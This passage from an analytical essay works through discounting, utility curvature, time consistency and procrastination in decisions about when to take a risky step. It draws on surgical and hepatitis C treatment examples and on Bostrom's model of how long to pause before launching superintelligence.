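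Whether that reluctance should count depends on the model's purpose. A forecast of public opinion should include it. If the model is meant to advise on what is prudent, it would be odd to recommend a longer wait because someone misjudges what a 50% chance means, and Bleichrodt and Pinto treat such distorted probabilities as a bias to remove. A settled dislike of gambling with one's life is harder to dismiss as a mistake, and a person who has it could reasonably choose a higher curvature than these studies suggest.

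### A procedure for choosing both numbers

A person can choose a consistent discount rate and curvature by answering a question about timing and a question about risk.

1. They should include every expected cause of death in m0 and m1, including wars and other catastrophes. The discount rate then needs to cover only pure time preference.

2. To find the discount rate, they can imagine a life of known length and ask how much less a temporary improvement would be worth if it came later. Someone who sees no reason to prefer the earlier date should use zero. Rates of 1.5% and 3% are useful alternatives for checking the result, but a rate taken from official guidance needs its other components removed first.

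3. To find the curvature, they can ask what risk of death, p, they would accept at most to exchange T1 certain years for a longer life of T2 certain years. Both lifespans should be short enough to imagine clearly. If V(T) is the discounted value of T years, (1 − e^(−ρT))/ρ, or simply T when ρ is zero, then

   γ = 1 + ln(1 − p) / ln(V(T2) / V(T1)).

A person who would accept up to a 40% risk to have 20 years instead of 10 gets a curvature of 0.26 with no discounting, 0.18 at 1.5% and 0.08 at 3%. At 5% the curvature is negative, which means discounting alone would make them more cautious than they say they are. This is a reason to lower the discount rate or reconsider their answer about risk.

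4. They should apply the curvature to each possible lifespan and average the results afterwards. A planner who averages first needs a separate reason for the curvature, since individual interviews do not measure it.

5. Whenever they change the discount rate, they should recalculate the curvature from the same answer about risk. Combining a high discount rate with a high curvature, as a table of every possible pair would do, describes someone far more cautious than the person who answered.

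6. They should repeat the calculation with exponential utility fitted to the same answer. For the person who would accept a 40% risk to double ten years, and who does not discount, this gives a κ of about 4.1%. Power utility would then let them accept a 93% risk to have 1,400 years instead of 40, while exponential utility would allow only 20%. If the best date also changes a great deal, they have to decide directly how much they value centuries of extra life, because their answers about 10 and 20 years cannot settle it.

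## Whether the plan holds when it is reconsidered

Every best date so far comes from a single calculation made at the start, but people can reconsider their plans. One reader of Bostrom's forum edition thought that this would undo the plan. Suppose the best launch date calculated today is three years away. A year from now, the people then alive will again have an average of 40 years left. Since the model counts only the interests of people alive at the time of the calculation, the reader expected the new best date to be three years away again, and the same every year after that.

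### Why the basic plan holds

Life expectancy may be the same at every review, but the risk falls. In the basic model, with 10% annual progress and no discounting, the best wait is three years when the risk is 25.6%. A year later the risk is 23.0% and the remaining wait is two years. After another year the risk is 20.7% and one year remains. At the end of the third year the risk reaches the stopping risk of 18.6%, and it is time to launch. The stopping risk does not change over this period because it depends on the death rates and the rate of progress, which are constant. The remaining wait could stay at three years only if the risk stopped falling, but without progress there would be no reason to wait at all.

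Adding a constant discount rate or a better life after success makes no difference to this result. If a person reviews the plan after s years, the value that they originally saw in any later date t splits into two parts:

E(t) = value of the first s years + e^(−(m0 + ρ)s) × value of the remaining plan, seen from the review.

The first s years are the same whichever later date the person chooses, and so is the factor that multiplies the value of the remaining plan. The date that looked best at the start therefore still looks best at the review. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, call this property *time consistency*, meaning that a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal at every later decision point. It depends on added years not losing value as they accumulate and on a constant discount rate, under which a year's delay reduces a benefit by the same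 proportion whether the year begins today or in a decade.

### Diminishing returns and the forgotten years

The objection has more force against Bostrom's model with diminishing returns. In his main example with a curvature of 0.26, a person who faces a 50% risk and 10% progress should wait 8.4 years, by which time the risk is 20.6%. Yet his table also has a column for people who start at a risk of 20%, and it tells them to wait another 1.1 years. Someone who ran the model afresh on each planned date would get these answers:

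| Calculation | Risk at the time | Further wait |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 8.4 years |
| On the first planned date | 20.6% | 1.3 years |
| On the second | 18.1% | 6 months |
| On the third | 17.1% | 4 months |
| On the fourth | 16.5% | 3 months |

This happens because the formula counts only future years. Under the first plan, the person is protected against the worst outcome, because even if the launch fails they will have had 8.4 more years of life. By the launch date they have lived those years, but a new calculation no longer counts them. An immediate failure would again leave them with a total of zero, so they want to wait a few more years.

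The postponements shrink because the risk keeps falling, but they never reach zero under power utility, which makes the first moments of remaining life infinitely valuable. The total delay therefore depends on how often the person reconsiders. Someone who decides once a year whether to launch or wait another year would launch at the eleventh review, when the risk is 15.7%. Someone who decides every morning whether to launch or wait a day would wait almost 17 years, until the risk was about 8.5%. By the original plan's standards, the yearly reviewer loses only about 1% of the attainable value, and the daily reviewer about 9%.

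The reader's objection is correct if the risk never falls. At a constant 50% risk, the person starts a new 1.7-year wait each time the last one ends, and so never launches.

Exponential utility causes much less postponement. In the same example, the recommended wait is 7.4 years at the start, and repeated reviews can extend it only to about 7.8. If the person doesn't discount and values each possible lifespan separately, exponential utility causes no postponement, because the years already lived scale the value of every option by the same factor.

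Committing to the first date prevents the repeated delays, but it also prevents the person from responding if surgery improves faster than expected or their illness gets worse. A better remedy is to include the years already lived whenever the person reconsiders the date. Moghimi and colleagues do this for software agents that learn by trial and error. Their agents keep a running total of past rewards, which the paper calls a "stock", and add it to the rewards still to come. With this total and the time elapsed, an agent can pursue its original goal from any later point.

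A person can do the same by adding the years lived since the first plan to both outcomes and continuing to discount from the original starting date. If they value each possible lifespan separately, the planned adoption date then stays exactly the same. In Bostrom's version, which averages over deaths during the wait, a survivor who carried forward only their own years would still postpone adoption by about three weeks.

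A person who treated the years before launch as protection when making the plan can't consistently ignore those years when the launch date arrives. The view that past years shouldn't affect a choice about the future is respectable, but someone who holds it should not have counted those years as protection in the first place.

### "Not today"

Some people put things off for a reason unrelated to diminishing returns. Bostrom describes a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. He says a constant discount rate could explain this only if it were around 50% a minute. At that rate, a pleasure ten minutes away would count for less than a thousandth of the same pleasure now, so the swimmer would not have made the trip to the beach.

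*Hyperbolic discounting* fits this behaviour better. It is steep for short delays and shallow for long ones. A common version gives a benefit t years away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Delaying a benefit from now to next year then halves its value, but delaying it from nine years away to ten reduces its value by only about 9%.

Some forms of hyperbolic discounting make people reverse their preferences as a date approaches. Moghimi and colleagues repeat an example in which someone chooses between $1 at one time and $1.10 one step later. With a constant discount rate, the person makes the same choice however far away the payments are. With some forms of hyperbolic discounting, the person takes the dollar if it is available now but waits for the $1.10 if the dollar is 365 steps away.

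The same reversal can postpone a risky step forever. Suppose an operation carries a 30% risk that will never fall, and success would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. With a constant discount rate, the patient should have the operation now or never. With weights of 1/(1 + t), the choices look like this:

| Plan | Value today, in years of present life |
|---|---|
| Operate now | 4.67 |
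| Operate in 2.2 years | 4.79 |
| Never operate | 3.22 |

The patient prefers to wait because an operation today would put the next two years at risk, and those years count heavily. But in 2.2 years the following two years will count just as heavily, so the patient will again prefer to wait 2.2 years. Each postponement appears to gain about 3%, but together the postponements lose the patient almost a third of what an immediate operation offered.

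This patient eventually stops postponing the operation because the risk keeps falling. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they first plan to have the operation after 10.7 years, when the risk will be 16.2%. If they keep reconsidering, they will wait 16.6 years, about six years longer than planned, until the risk is 8.7%.

Hyperbolic discounting doesn't always favour delay. Moghimi and colleagues calculated the best plans for simulated agents that could each pursue one of six rewards, some near and risky, others distant and safer. An agent that maximised average reward chose a nearer reward under hyperbolic discounting than under constant discounting, while two cautious agents chose more distant ones.

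A patient who doesn't foresee changing their mind will sincerely promise, each time they reconsider, to have the operation in 2.2 years. If they do foresee it, they will know that they won't keep the promise unless something enforces it, so they will compare having the operation now with having it when they would actually go through with it. In this example, they should have it now if they expect that they would otherwise delay it by more than about seven years. They could also keep to the 2.2-year plan by setting a penalty for cancelling, or by letting someone else hold them to the date.

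Bostrom uses hyperbolic discounting to explain how a temporary pause in AI development might become permanent. When the launch date arrives, the people in charge postpone the launch, and they do so again on the next date. He expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion. The mechanism is plausible, but he offers no evidence that institutions discount this way. Fixed procedures might make them better than individuals at keeping to a date.

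### When new people take over the decision

Repeated delay can also happen when no one changes their mind. Bostrom imagines that the people who influence a launch always come from a group that benefits from waiting decades, such as people who are neither very old nor very sick. By the time their chosen date arrives, younger people may have replaced them and have their own reasons to wait.

If everyone had the same constant death rate, replacing the decision-makers would not matter, because their successors would have the same stopping risk. The problem arises when death rates rise with age. The formula for the stopping risk still works if m0 is the person's death rate at launch, so a young decision-maker plans to launch when they are older and have more to gain. But a successor who is young on that date has less to gain from launching then.

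Suppose that 35-year-olds always make the decision, and that their yearly death rate is 0.1% and doubles every eight years as they age. With a starting risk of 50%, 10% progress and no discounting, the first group would choose to launch in about 22 years, at a risk of 5.2%. If a new group of 35-year-olds is in charge by then, it would wait about 11 years more, and the group after that another six. Once later groups have also waited, the launch comes after almost 50 years in total, more than twice the delay the first group wanted, at a risk below 0.3%.

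The delay would never end if 22-year-olds always made the decision. Their annual death rate is about 0.07%, the same rate Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, so launching would not lower their current risk of dying. Each group would plan to launch before growing old, but a new group of 22-year-olds would replace it before that date and postpone the launch again. The delay would end if a launch also improved quality of life, because even the healthiest young people would then lose something by waiting.

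### The Keeler–Cretin paradox

Health economists found a similar problem in programmes that cost money now and save lives. In *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* (1983), Keeler and Cretin showed that if analysts discount health at a lower rate than costs, delaying a programme always makes it look more cost-effective.

If analysts discount costs at 3.5% and health at 1.5%, a programme that costs £1 million and gains 100 QALYs whenever it starts looks better the later it starts. Each QALY costs £10,000 if the programme starts now. Starting in ten years reduces the discounted cost by 29% but the discounted health gain by only 14%, so each QALY appears to cost £8,227. With a 50-year delay, the figure falls to £3,770. An analyst who chose the start date with the lowest cost per QALY would therefore never start the programme. Using the same discount rate for both removes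 the paradox, because each QALY then costs £10,000 whenever the programme starts.

Defenders of different rates can reply that the right thing to maximise is the value of the health gain minus its cost, not the ratio. If a QALY is worth £20,000, this net value is £1 million if the programme starts today and peaks at about £1.016 million with a delay of 7.4 years. If a QALY is worth more than about £23,100, the programme should start at once.

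This reply limits the delay in the first plan, but the plan must also hold when it is reviewed. If a QALY is still worth £20,000 after 7.4 years, the analyst faces the original choice again and will postpone for another 7.4 years. However, the usual reason for discounting health less than money is that people will value health more as they grow richer. If the value of a QALY rises by about 2% a year, enough to account for the gap between the two rates, it will have reached £23,100 by the planned date, and the programme should start then. The plan can therefore stay stable under different rates, provided that analysts also update the value of health.

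Another reply is that health services seldom face the choice that Keeler and Cretin describe. A health service usually decides which treatments to fund from this year's budget, and may be unable to save the money for later. A programme that starts in 50 years is also a different programme, because it will treat different people. These points explain why health services don't postpone everything, but they don't help someone who can choose the date.

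Bostrom's model avoids the paradox because it measures the danger and the benefit in QALYs and discounts them at the same rate. The paradox could return if someone added the financial costs of a launch and discounted them faster than the QALYs.

### Telling a justified extension from procrastination

The person should prepare for reviews when making the first plan by writing down the stopping risk, the date, and the risk they expect at each review. If everything has gone as expected, the danger of the step and the benefits of waiting don't justify more time, because the plan already allowed for them.

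Suppose the original plan was to launch after 9.4 years, assuming no discounting and a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year. After five years, the risk should be 29.5%. The table shows what the person should do if the risk is different.

| Risk after five years | Progress expected from then on | Stopping risk | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.5% (as planned) | 10% a year | 18.6% | 4.4 years |
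| 20% | 10% a year | 18.6% | 8 months |
| 40% | 10% a year | 18.6% | 7.3 years |
| 40% | 4.4% a year | 34.9% | 3.1 years |
| 40% | 1% a year | 69.3% | none |

Whether disappointing progress justifies a longer wait depends on how fast the risk will fall from now on. If the risk is still 40% because of a temporary setback, and it will now fall by 10% a year, the person should wait almost three years longer than planned. But if progress continues at the 4.4% a year they have seen so far, they should launch earlier than planned, because waiting lowers the risk by less than they thought. Anyone who asks for more time because safety work has gone slowly therefore needs to explain why it will speed up.

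Other changes can also justify a new date, such as a lower death rate while waiting or a test that reveals an unexpected danger. The person should put the change into the original calculation, including any years they carried forward, and check whether it accounts for the whole extension. A reason that was equally true at the last review, such as "another year would make it safer", does not justify a new date.

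Someone considering a delay can also ask whether the same argument for waiting will still apply on the new date. If it will, they are in effect proposing never to adopt, and they should compare that option with adopting now. They can test their sincerity by asking whether they would accept a binding commitment to the new date, with exceptions only for specified kinds of news. Someone who wants six more months but refuses any such commitment probably expects to delay again.

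## When the risk or the death rate changes unevenly

The formula for the stopping risk assumes steady progress and a constant death rate until adoption. Real progress is often less regular: surgeons may use one technique for years and then switch to a much safer one, as they did when endovascular repair of aneurysms arrived. A person who sees that waiting one more year isn't worthwhile may therefore act at once and miss a better date two or three years away.

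### Why comparing this year with next can fail

The patient in the earlier example has ten years to live with the disease and could expect 30 after a successful operation. Suppose the operation now kills 25% of patients and the risk is falling by only one percentage point a year, but in three years surgeons will have a new technique that cuts it to 5%.

| Date of operation | Chance of living to the operation | Risk of the operation | Expected years in total |
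|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100% | 25% | 22.5 |
| In 1 year | 90.5% | 24% | 21.6 |
| In 2 years | 81.9% | 23% | 20.7 |
| In 3 years | 74.1% | 5% | 23.7 |
| In 4 years | 67.0% | 4% | 22.6 |

A patient who compares today with next year will have the operation today. So will a patient who puts the current rate of progress into the formula, because the formula then gives a stopping risk of 47%. Both lose 1.2 expected years compared with waiting for the new technique. Under steady progress, waiting slightly longer stops helping at only one date, but when progress speeds up this can happen at several dates, and today may be one of them without being the best.

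The remedy is to calculate the value of every candidate date and choose the highest. For someone who values all years equally, adopting at time t gives

E(t) = L(t) + S(t) × (1 − P(t)) / m1,

where S(t) is the chance of living until t and L(t) is the number of years the person can expect to live before then. Both can come from a table of yearly death rates, so the death rate can change as unevenly as the risk. This patient can ignore dates more than 4.7 years away, because even a perfectly safe operation would then be worth less than today's.

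Comparing acting now with waiting a year is still reliable if death rates are constant and progress only slows down, because each year of waiting removes less risk than the year before. The comparison can fail if progress will speed up, so a patient has reason to ask surgeons about techniques in development as well as recent results.

The forecast may be wrong. If the new technique hasn't arrived after three years and the patient then has the old operation at a risk of 22%, waiting gives only 19.9 expected years, compared with 22.5 for operating today. Waiting is better only if the technique has at least a 68% chance of arriving on time.

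### Waiting for a treatment still in development

Salomon pointed out in the *BMJ* in 2004 that economic evaluations in medicine usually ignored future advances in treatment, even though these could matter a great deal when innovation was rapid. *Irreversible treatment decisions under consideration of the research and development pipeline* (Shechter, Alagoz and Roberts, 2010) includes such advances in a model of when a patient should start treatment. The model covers treatments that seriously reduce quality of life and prevent the patient from benefiting from any later discovery.

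Their model is a Markov decision process, in which a patient's situation changes partly by chance and the patient decides at each stage whether to accept treatment or wait. Both the arrival of a new therapy and its effect are uncertain. In their numerical example, leaving therapies in development out of the model changed the recommended policy, so patients who followed the resulting policy would sometimes make the wrong choice.

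Many patients with hepatitis C faced a similar decision in the early 2010s. The virus can scar the liver over many years and cause liver failure or cancer. *Expert opinion on the treatment of patients with chronic hepatitis C* describes the older treatment, which combined interferon and ribavirin for 24 to 48 weeks. This treatment cleared the virus in about 80% of patients with genotypes 2 and 3, but in only 40–50% of those with genotype 1.

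Better hepatitis C drugs came in steps. Boceprevir and telaprevir raised the cure rate for genotype 1 when added to the older treatment. But as Petta and Craxì (2012) noted in *Therapeutic algorithms for chronic hepatitis C in the DAA era*, they also made treatment more complicated, expensive and risky. Newer combinations then replaced interferon entirely. *Qualitative analysis of patient-centered decision attributes associated with initiating hepatitis C treatment* describes patients facing "a constant horizon of potentially better medications", whereas they had previously weighed only side effects, length of treatment and the chance of a cure.

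*Optimizing Patient Treatment Decisions in an Era of Rapid Technological Advances* (Liu, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Brandeau, 2013) models this choice over three periods and calculates the lowest effectiveness at which a patient should accept the current treatment instead of waiting. This threshold is higher when patients expect larger improvements. Under conditions that are common in chronic diseases, the threshold falls over time, so a treatment worth refusing at first can become worth accepting even if it hasn't improved. Healthier patients should wait longer, while older and sicker patients should be more willing to accept what is available.

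An older patient has less time to benefit from a future drug, but the infection also has less time to harm them. *Patient-important benefits of clearing the hepatitis C virus through treatment* simulated how often a cure would lengthen a patient's life. The chance was 57.9% for a 30-year-old who already had cirrhosis (severe scarring), but only 1.6% for a 60-year-old with mild scarring. Healio (2014) quotes the researchers as saying that doctors would have to cure about 35 times as many of the older patients to prevent the same number of deaths from the virus. An older patient with mild disease may therefore reasonably refuse a harsh treatment, even if no better drug is coming.

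*Estimating cost-effectiveness associated with all-oral regimen for chronic hepatitis C in China* estimated how long patients could wait for the new drugs before interferon became the better choice. It measured net benefit, the money value of the health gained minus the extra cost. If the new drugs were available immediately, they would add 0.79 QALYs compared with interferon, for a net benefit of $6,832. After a one-year wait, they would add 0.62 QALYs, for a net benefit of $3,115. After two years, the net benefit would be negative. A patient should therefore wait if the drugs will arrive within a year and otherwise take interferon now. This limit accounts for the price of the drugs. A patient who cared only about health could reasonably wait longer, since most of the health gain remains after a one-year delay.

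Waiting for a lower price is much harder to justify. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of treatment timing considering the future entry of lower-cost generics* compared treating patients immediately with expensive patented drugs to waiting for cheap generics. Immediate treatment almost always cost less per QALY gained, despite the large fall in price. Patients who waited would get sicker and then receive a treatment that was no more effective.

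Hepatitis treatment also differs from a potentially fatal operation because a patient whose treatment fails can usually try again. Petta and Craxì report that the first new drugs raised cure rates even among people who had already been treated. Someone whom interferon didn't cure had endured months of side effects but could still be cured later, so the case for waiting was weaker than in the model by Shechter and colleagues.

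Many patients did wait for the new drugs. According to teaching material from the University of Washington, clinics lacked the capacity for the resulting surge, which is partly why doctors for a time ranked patients by priority. Doctors no longer use that ranking. AASLD-IDSA's *When and in Whom to Initiate HCV Therapy*, the current American guidance, advises treatment early in the disease, before severe liver damage. Cure rates are now very high, so patients have little to gain by waiting for better drugs.

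### A burst of safety progress before launch

Bostrom expects the safety of superintelligence to improve unevenly too. Until an AGI system exists, safety researchers can study only its predecessors. After developers build one but before they deploy it, researchers can examine the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects rapid gains at first, then slower ones as researchers run out of easy problems.

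His model therefore has two phases: Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before launch. During the pause, safety work reduces risk by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, either 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. The first 0.3 years remove 30% of the risk present when the pause began. After 1.3 years, 48% is gone, but another five years at the 5% rate raise the total only to 60%.

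The table gives some of the best pauses, assuming his medium discount rate and curvature, and that life is twice as good after launch. The starting risk is the risk at the beginning of Phase 1.

| Length of Phase 1 and yearly progress | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (5% progress late in the pause) | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
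| 5 years, 10% | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 10 years, 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years, 10% | now | now | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Many of the pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because progress slows at those times. Without diminishing returns, the stopping risk is 11.6% while progress is 25% a year, and it jumps to 37.3% when progress drops to 5%. If the risk is between those two figures after 1.3 years, the planner should launch then.

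The length of the pause therefore depends heavily on when the rapid progress ends, and Bostrom assumes the end dates. His reasons for expecting a burst of progress are plausible, but he has no data on how large or long it would be.

### Whether to hurry towards the pause

Bostrom also lets the planner shorten Phase 1. Suppose it would normally take ten years, with 5% progress a year and a starting risk of 50%. The best plan is to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch is 26%, compared with 16% if developers take the full ten years and then pause for the same 1.3 years. The planner accepts the higher risk because 22% of people would die during those ten years, and because discounting reduces the value of a later launch.

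Waiting is still sometimes best. For example, if Phase 1 would take five years at 10% progress and the starting risk is 80%, the best launch date is three years after AGI would normally have become available.

The advice to hurry also depends on whether the pause happens. The next table shows the value of four plans in the ten-year case with a starting risk of 50%. Values are in discounted years of life at present quality and leave out diminishing returns.

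| Plan | No pause | Pause of 1.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Reach AGI immediately | 32.6 | 46.0 |
| Reach AGI in ten years | 34.0 | 37.9 |

Reaching AGI quickly is slightly worse than reaching it slowly if developers launch as soon as they can, but much better if they pause. If a pause is equally likely at either speed, fast development is better as long as the chance of a pause exceeds about 15%. But a race to build AGI might make a pause less likely. If slow development guaranteed a pause, fast development would be better only if it left at least a 40% chance of one.

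Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He assumes developers can save the ten years without raising the risk in any other way, such as by cutting corners. A planner who doubts this assumption has less reason to hurry.

### Replacing a date with a rule

The phased model assumes that the planner knows the risk. Bostrom also models a planner who starts with seven equally likely values for the risk, from 1% to 99%, and learns more from safety tests. Researchers run a new test each time their work has removed another 20% of the remaining risk. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk at that moment.

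The planner uses each result to update the probabilities of the seven values. Suppose AGI is already available, so there is no Phase 1. By the first test, about two months into the pause, safety work has made the system less dangerous, reducing the average risk from 50% to 40%. The test doesn't change the system, but it lowers the planner's estimate of the risk to 24% after a pass or raises it to 64% after a failure.

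When the planner can run tests, the best plan is a rule that gives a decision for every combination of date and test results. The planner launches early after a run of passes and keeps working after failures. Bostrom finds this rule by working backwards from a distant final date. At each step, he compares the value of launching with the value of waiting for more evidence. This method also avoids the error of looking only one year ahead.

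With no Phase 1 and 5% progress late in the pause, the average wait is 1.4 years if the true starting risk is 1%, 4.9 years if it is 50% and 8.9 years if it is 99%. A planner who knew that the risk was only 1% would launch at once, so in that case uncertainty delays the launch by an average of 1.4 years. The next table compares the best rule with the best fixed pause for a planner who has the same uncertainty but no tests.

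| Length of Phase 1 and later progress | Average pause without tests | With tests | Average risk at launch without tests | With tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 5% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| None, 10% | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 3.0% |
| 5 years, 10% | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| 20 years, 10% | 3.6 months | 3.0 months | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.1% |

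Testing can shorten or lengthen the pause. In the second row, a planner without tests has to wait 6.3 years even if the system was safe from the start, whereas one with tests can launch a safe system much sooner. The average risk at launch rises slightly, but the time saved outweighs the added risk.

The gains look small, which Bostrom says is partly because his tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. In the first row, researchers run only four tests in the first six years, after about two months, seven months, 20 months and six years. A single pass is also weak evidence, because a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five.

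The model may still overstate the value of repeated tests, because it treats each result as independent once the risk is known. If every test had the same blind spot, a dangerous system could pass all of them, so a run of passes would be much less reassuring. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

He defines the seven values as the possible risks when AGI becomes available, but the published launch risks fit only if those values apply at the beginning of Phase 1. In the last row, 20 years of progress have therefore removed most of the danger before the first test, so testing adds little.

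### If people almost stop dying

The death rate before adoption can also change suddenly. Suppose medicine reduces it to one in 1,400 a year without superintelligence, the same rate that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch. A launch would then no longer lengthen anyone's life. If it didn't improve life either, nobody should accept any risk for it.

A launch that would make life twice as good can still be worth some risk. For each of three death rates before launch, the table gives the stopping risk and the best wait if the risk starts at 50%. It uses the formula for steady progress, with progress of 10% a year and no diminishing returns.

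| Discount rate | Death rate 1 in 20 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.0%, 4.2 years | 18.9%, 9.2 years | 0.3%, 47.5 years |
| 1.5% | 33.5%, 3.8 years | 22.1%, 7.7 years | 6.5%, 19.4 years |
| 3% | 34.9%, 3.4 years | 24.7%, 6.7 years | 11.3%, 14.1 years |

The choice of discount rate moves the best adoption date by two and a half years at today's death rate, but by more than 33 years if the death rate falls almost to zero. A person who doesn't discount can then wait decades with little chance of missing the better life, so they have almost no reason to accept a risk. But someone who discounts at 3% still loses value every year that the better life is delayed.

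The same pattern appears when Bostrom changes the death rate at the beginning of the pause in his phased model. These are his best pauses with no Phase 1 and 5% progress late in the pause:

| Starting risk | Death rate unchanged, 3% discounting | Doubles, 3% | Falls to 1 in 1,400, 3% | Falls to 1 in 1,400, 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
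| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

Bostrom says that at a 3% discount rate, the fall in deaths lengthens the pause "but not dramatically so". That is true for low starting risks, but at a starting risk of 80% the pause nearly triples. He recognises that people with a low discount rate would wait a long time, but doesn't publish results for a rate of zero. With a starting risk of 50%, no discounting and no diminishing returns, the best pause would be about 129 years, and 91% of people would still be alive at the end of it.

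He thinks that if the death rate changes suddenly around the arrival of AGI, it is more likely to rise than fall. Near-AGI systems might help people make biological weapons or increase the danger of war, whereas new medicines need years of trials before they reach most patients. A higher death rate during the wait favours a shorter pause, though doubling it has only a modest effect in most of his cases.

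The prospect of a medical breakthrough can affect when to launch, even before the breakthrough arrives. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about as much risk of death as waiting 9.5 years does now, because people would face five years at the present death rate and 45 at a tenth of it. A launch that had seemed urgent could reasonably wait until safety work had removed nearly all the risk.

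He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, but even a moderate chance of one would change his simplest result. Suppose medicine is certain to reduce the annual death rate to one in 1,400 ten years from now, whether or not anyone launches superintelligence. People alive today could then expect to live about 1,099 more years on average without a launch, instead of 40. With no discounting and no change in quality of life, the break-even risk would fall from 97.1% to 21.5%. If the breakthrough had only a 50% chance of happening, the break-even risk would be 59.3%.

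## Deciding for many people at once

A patient can choose the date of their own operation, but superintelligence would launch for everyone on the same day. People with different death rates would prefer different launch dates. The table applies the discounted formula, without diminishing returns, to Bostrom's main example. The discount rate is 3%, life is twice as good after a success, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

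| Years left without a launch | Stopping risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.7% | 3 months |
| 20 | 34.9% | 3.4 years |
| 40 | 24.7% | 6.7 years |
| 60 | 20.6% | 8.4 years |

Someone with 10 years left would accept more than twice the risk that someone with 60 years left would. Hardship has a similar but smaller effect. If a person with 40 years left has a life half as good as in the example, a success would make it four times better, and their best wait falls from 6.7 years to 5.

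### What a planner should average

Suppose half of a group has ten years left and the other half has 60. A planner who wants one date for all of them could average several things, and the answers differ:

| What the planner averages | Launch date |
|---|---|
| Today's death rates | 2.7 years |
| The value each person places on each date | 3.2 years |
| Preferred dates | 4.3 years |
| Life expectancies | 6.1 years |

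Only the second method gives the group the most expected value. If the launch came after 6.1 years instead of 3.2, each person in the longer-lived half would gain the equivalent of 2.4 years of present life, but each person in the other half would lose 4.3. Averaging life expectancies obscures this loss because it treats everyone as having 35 years left, and people with that long left lose little by waiting.

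If a success would give everyone the same future, as Bostrom assumes, the planner can use the ordinary formula with the average death rate among the people still alive on the launch date. Today's average is slightly too high in this example because the people with the highest death rates die first.

The shortcut exposes an inconsistency in Bostrom's figures. He converts an average remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. In a world of eight billion people, that would mean about 550,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 he cites. Most people die late in life, so a population can have an average of 40 years left and still lose only about 0.8% of its members this year. At that rate, the stopping risk in the main example is 15.7% instead of 24.7%, and the wait from a 50% risk is 11 years instead of 6.7. The death rate of people now alive will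 rise as they age, so the best wait is somewhat shorter than 11 years, but his constant rate still overstates deaths in the first years of delay.

Averaging discount rates causes a different problem. Take two people with 40 years left, one who doesn't discount and one who discounts at 5%. Their best waits are 9.2 and 5.7 years. Using their average rate of 2.5% gives a wait of seven years, but maximizing the sum of their values gives 9.2, the same as the patient person's best wait. That person's values dominate the sum almost completely, because a success is worth 2,800 years of present life to them and only 39 to the other. If the planner instead gives equal weight to each person's gain from launching on their own best date, the best wait is 6.6 years. The model doesn't determine how much weight each person should get, so the planner has to choose.

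When people have different curvatures, the wait that maximizes the sum of their utilities depends on the unit of time. Suppose one person has no diminishing returns to lifespan and another has a curvature of 0.35. Adding up Bostrom's power utilities gives a best wait of 7.3 years if the planner measures life in years, but 6.8 years if the planner measures it in days, because switching to days multiplies the first person's utility by 365 and the second's by only 46. A planner can avoid this by asking how many guaranteed years of life each person would accept in exchange for each plan, and adding up those years. This still assumes that a guaranteed year is worth the same to everyone.

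### Priority to the worse off

Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the worse off have less to lose and more to gain, and those who are old or sick may not live to see a safer launch. In the group above, giving double weight to the people with ten years left brings the best launch date forward from 3.2 years to 1.9 and raises the risk at launch from 36% to 41%.

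Bostrom argues that people in rich countries have more years left on average than people in poor countries, because they live long enough to more than offset being older. The younger populations of poor countries would therefore not be a reason to expect the poor to prefer a later date.

The old are worse off if we count the years a person has left, but the young are worse off if we count the years already lived, and giving priority to the worse off then favors a later launch. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong to say that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely because he has lived less so far.

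Bostrom finds total lifespan more plausible, and it gives both children an equal claim. In rich countries, if medicine keeps improving at its recent pace, the young can expect longer total lives than most older adults, so this measure again favours an earlier launch. In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates the pattern, and he leaves the question open.

This priority is separate from diminishing returns. A poor person may benefit more from $100 than a rich person, but a prioritarian would favour the poor person even if both benefited equally. A planner can use both ideas as long as they don't count priority twice, by raising the curvature to express it and then adding priority weights.

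The argument also holds only if the worse off receive the benefits. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and individuals may gain more from a launch than others, but treats this as outside the scope of his paper. Suppose a successful launch raised a poor person's life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, while still doubling their quality of life. Their stopping risk would fall from 24.7% to 19.7%, so they would want to wait longer than someone who could expect the full 1,400 years.

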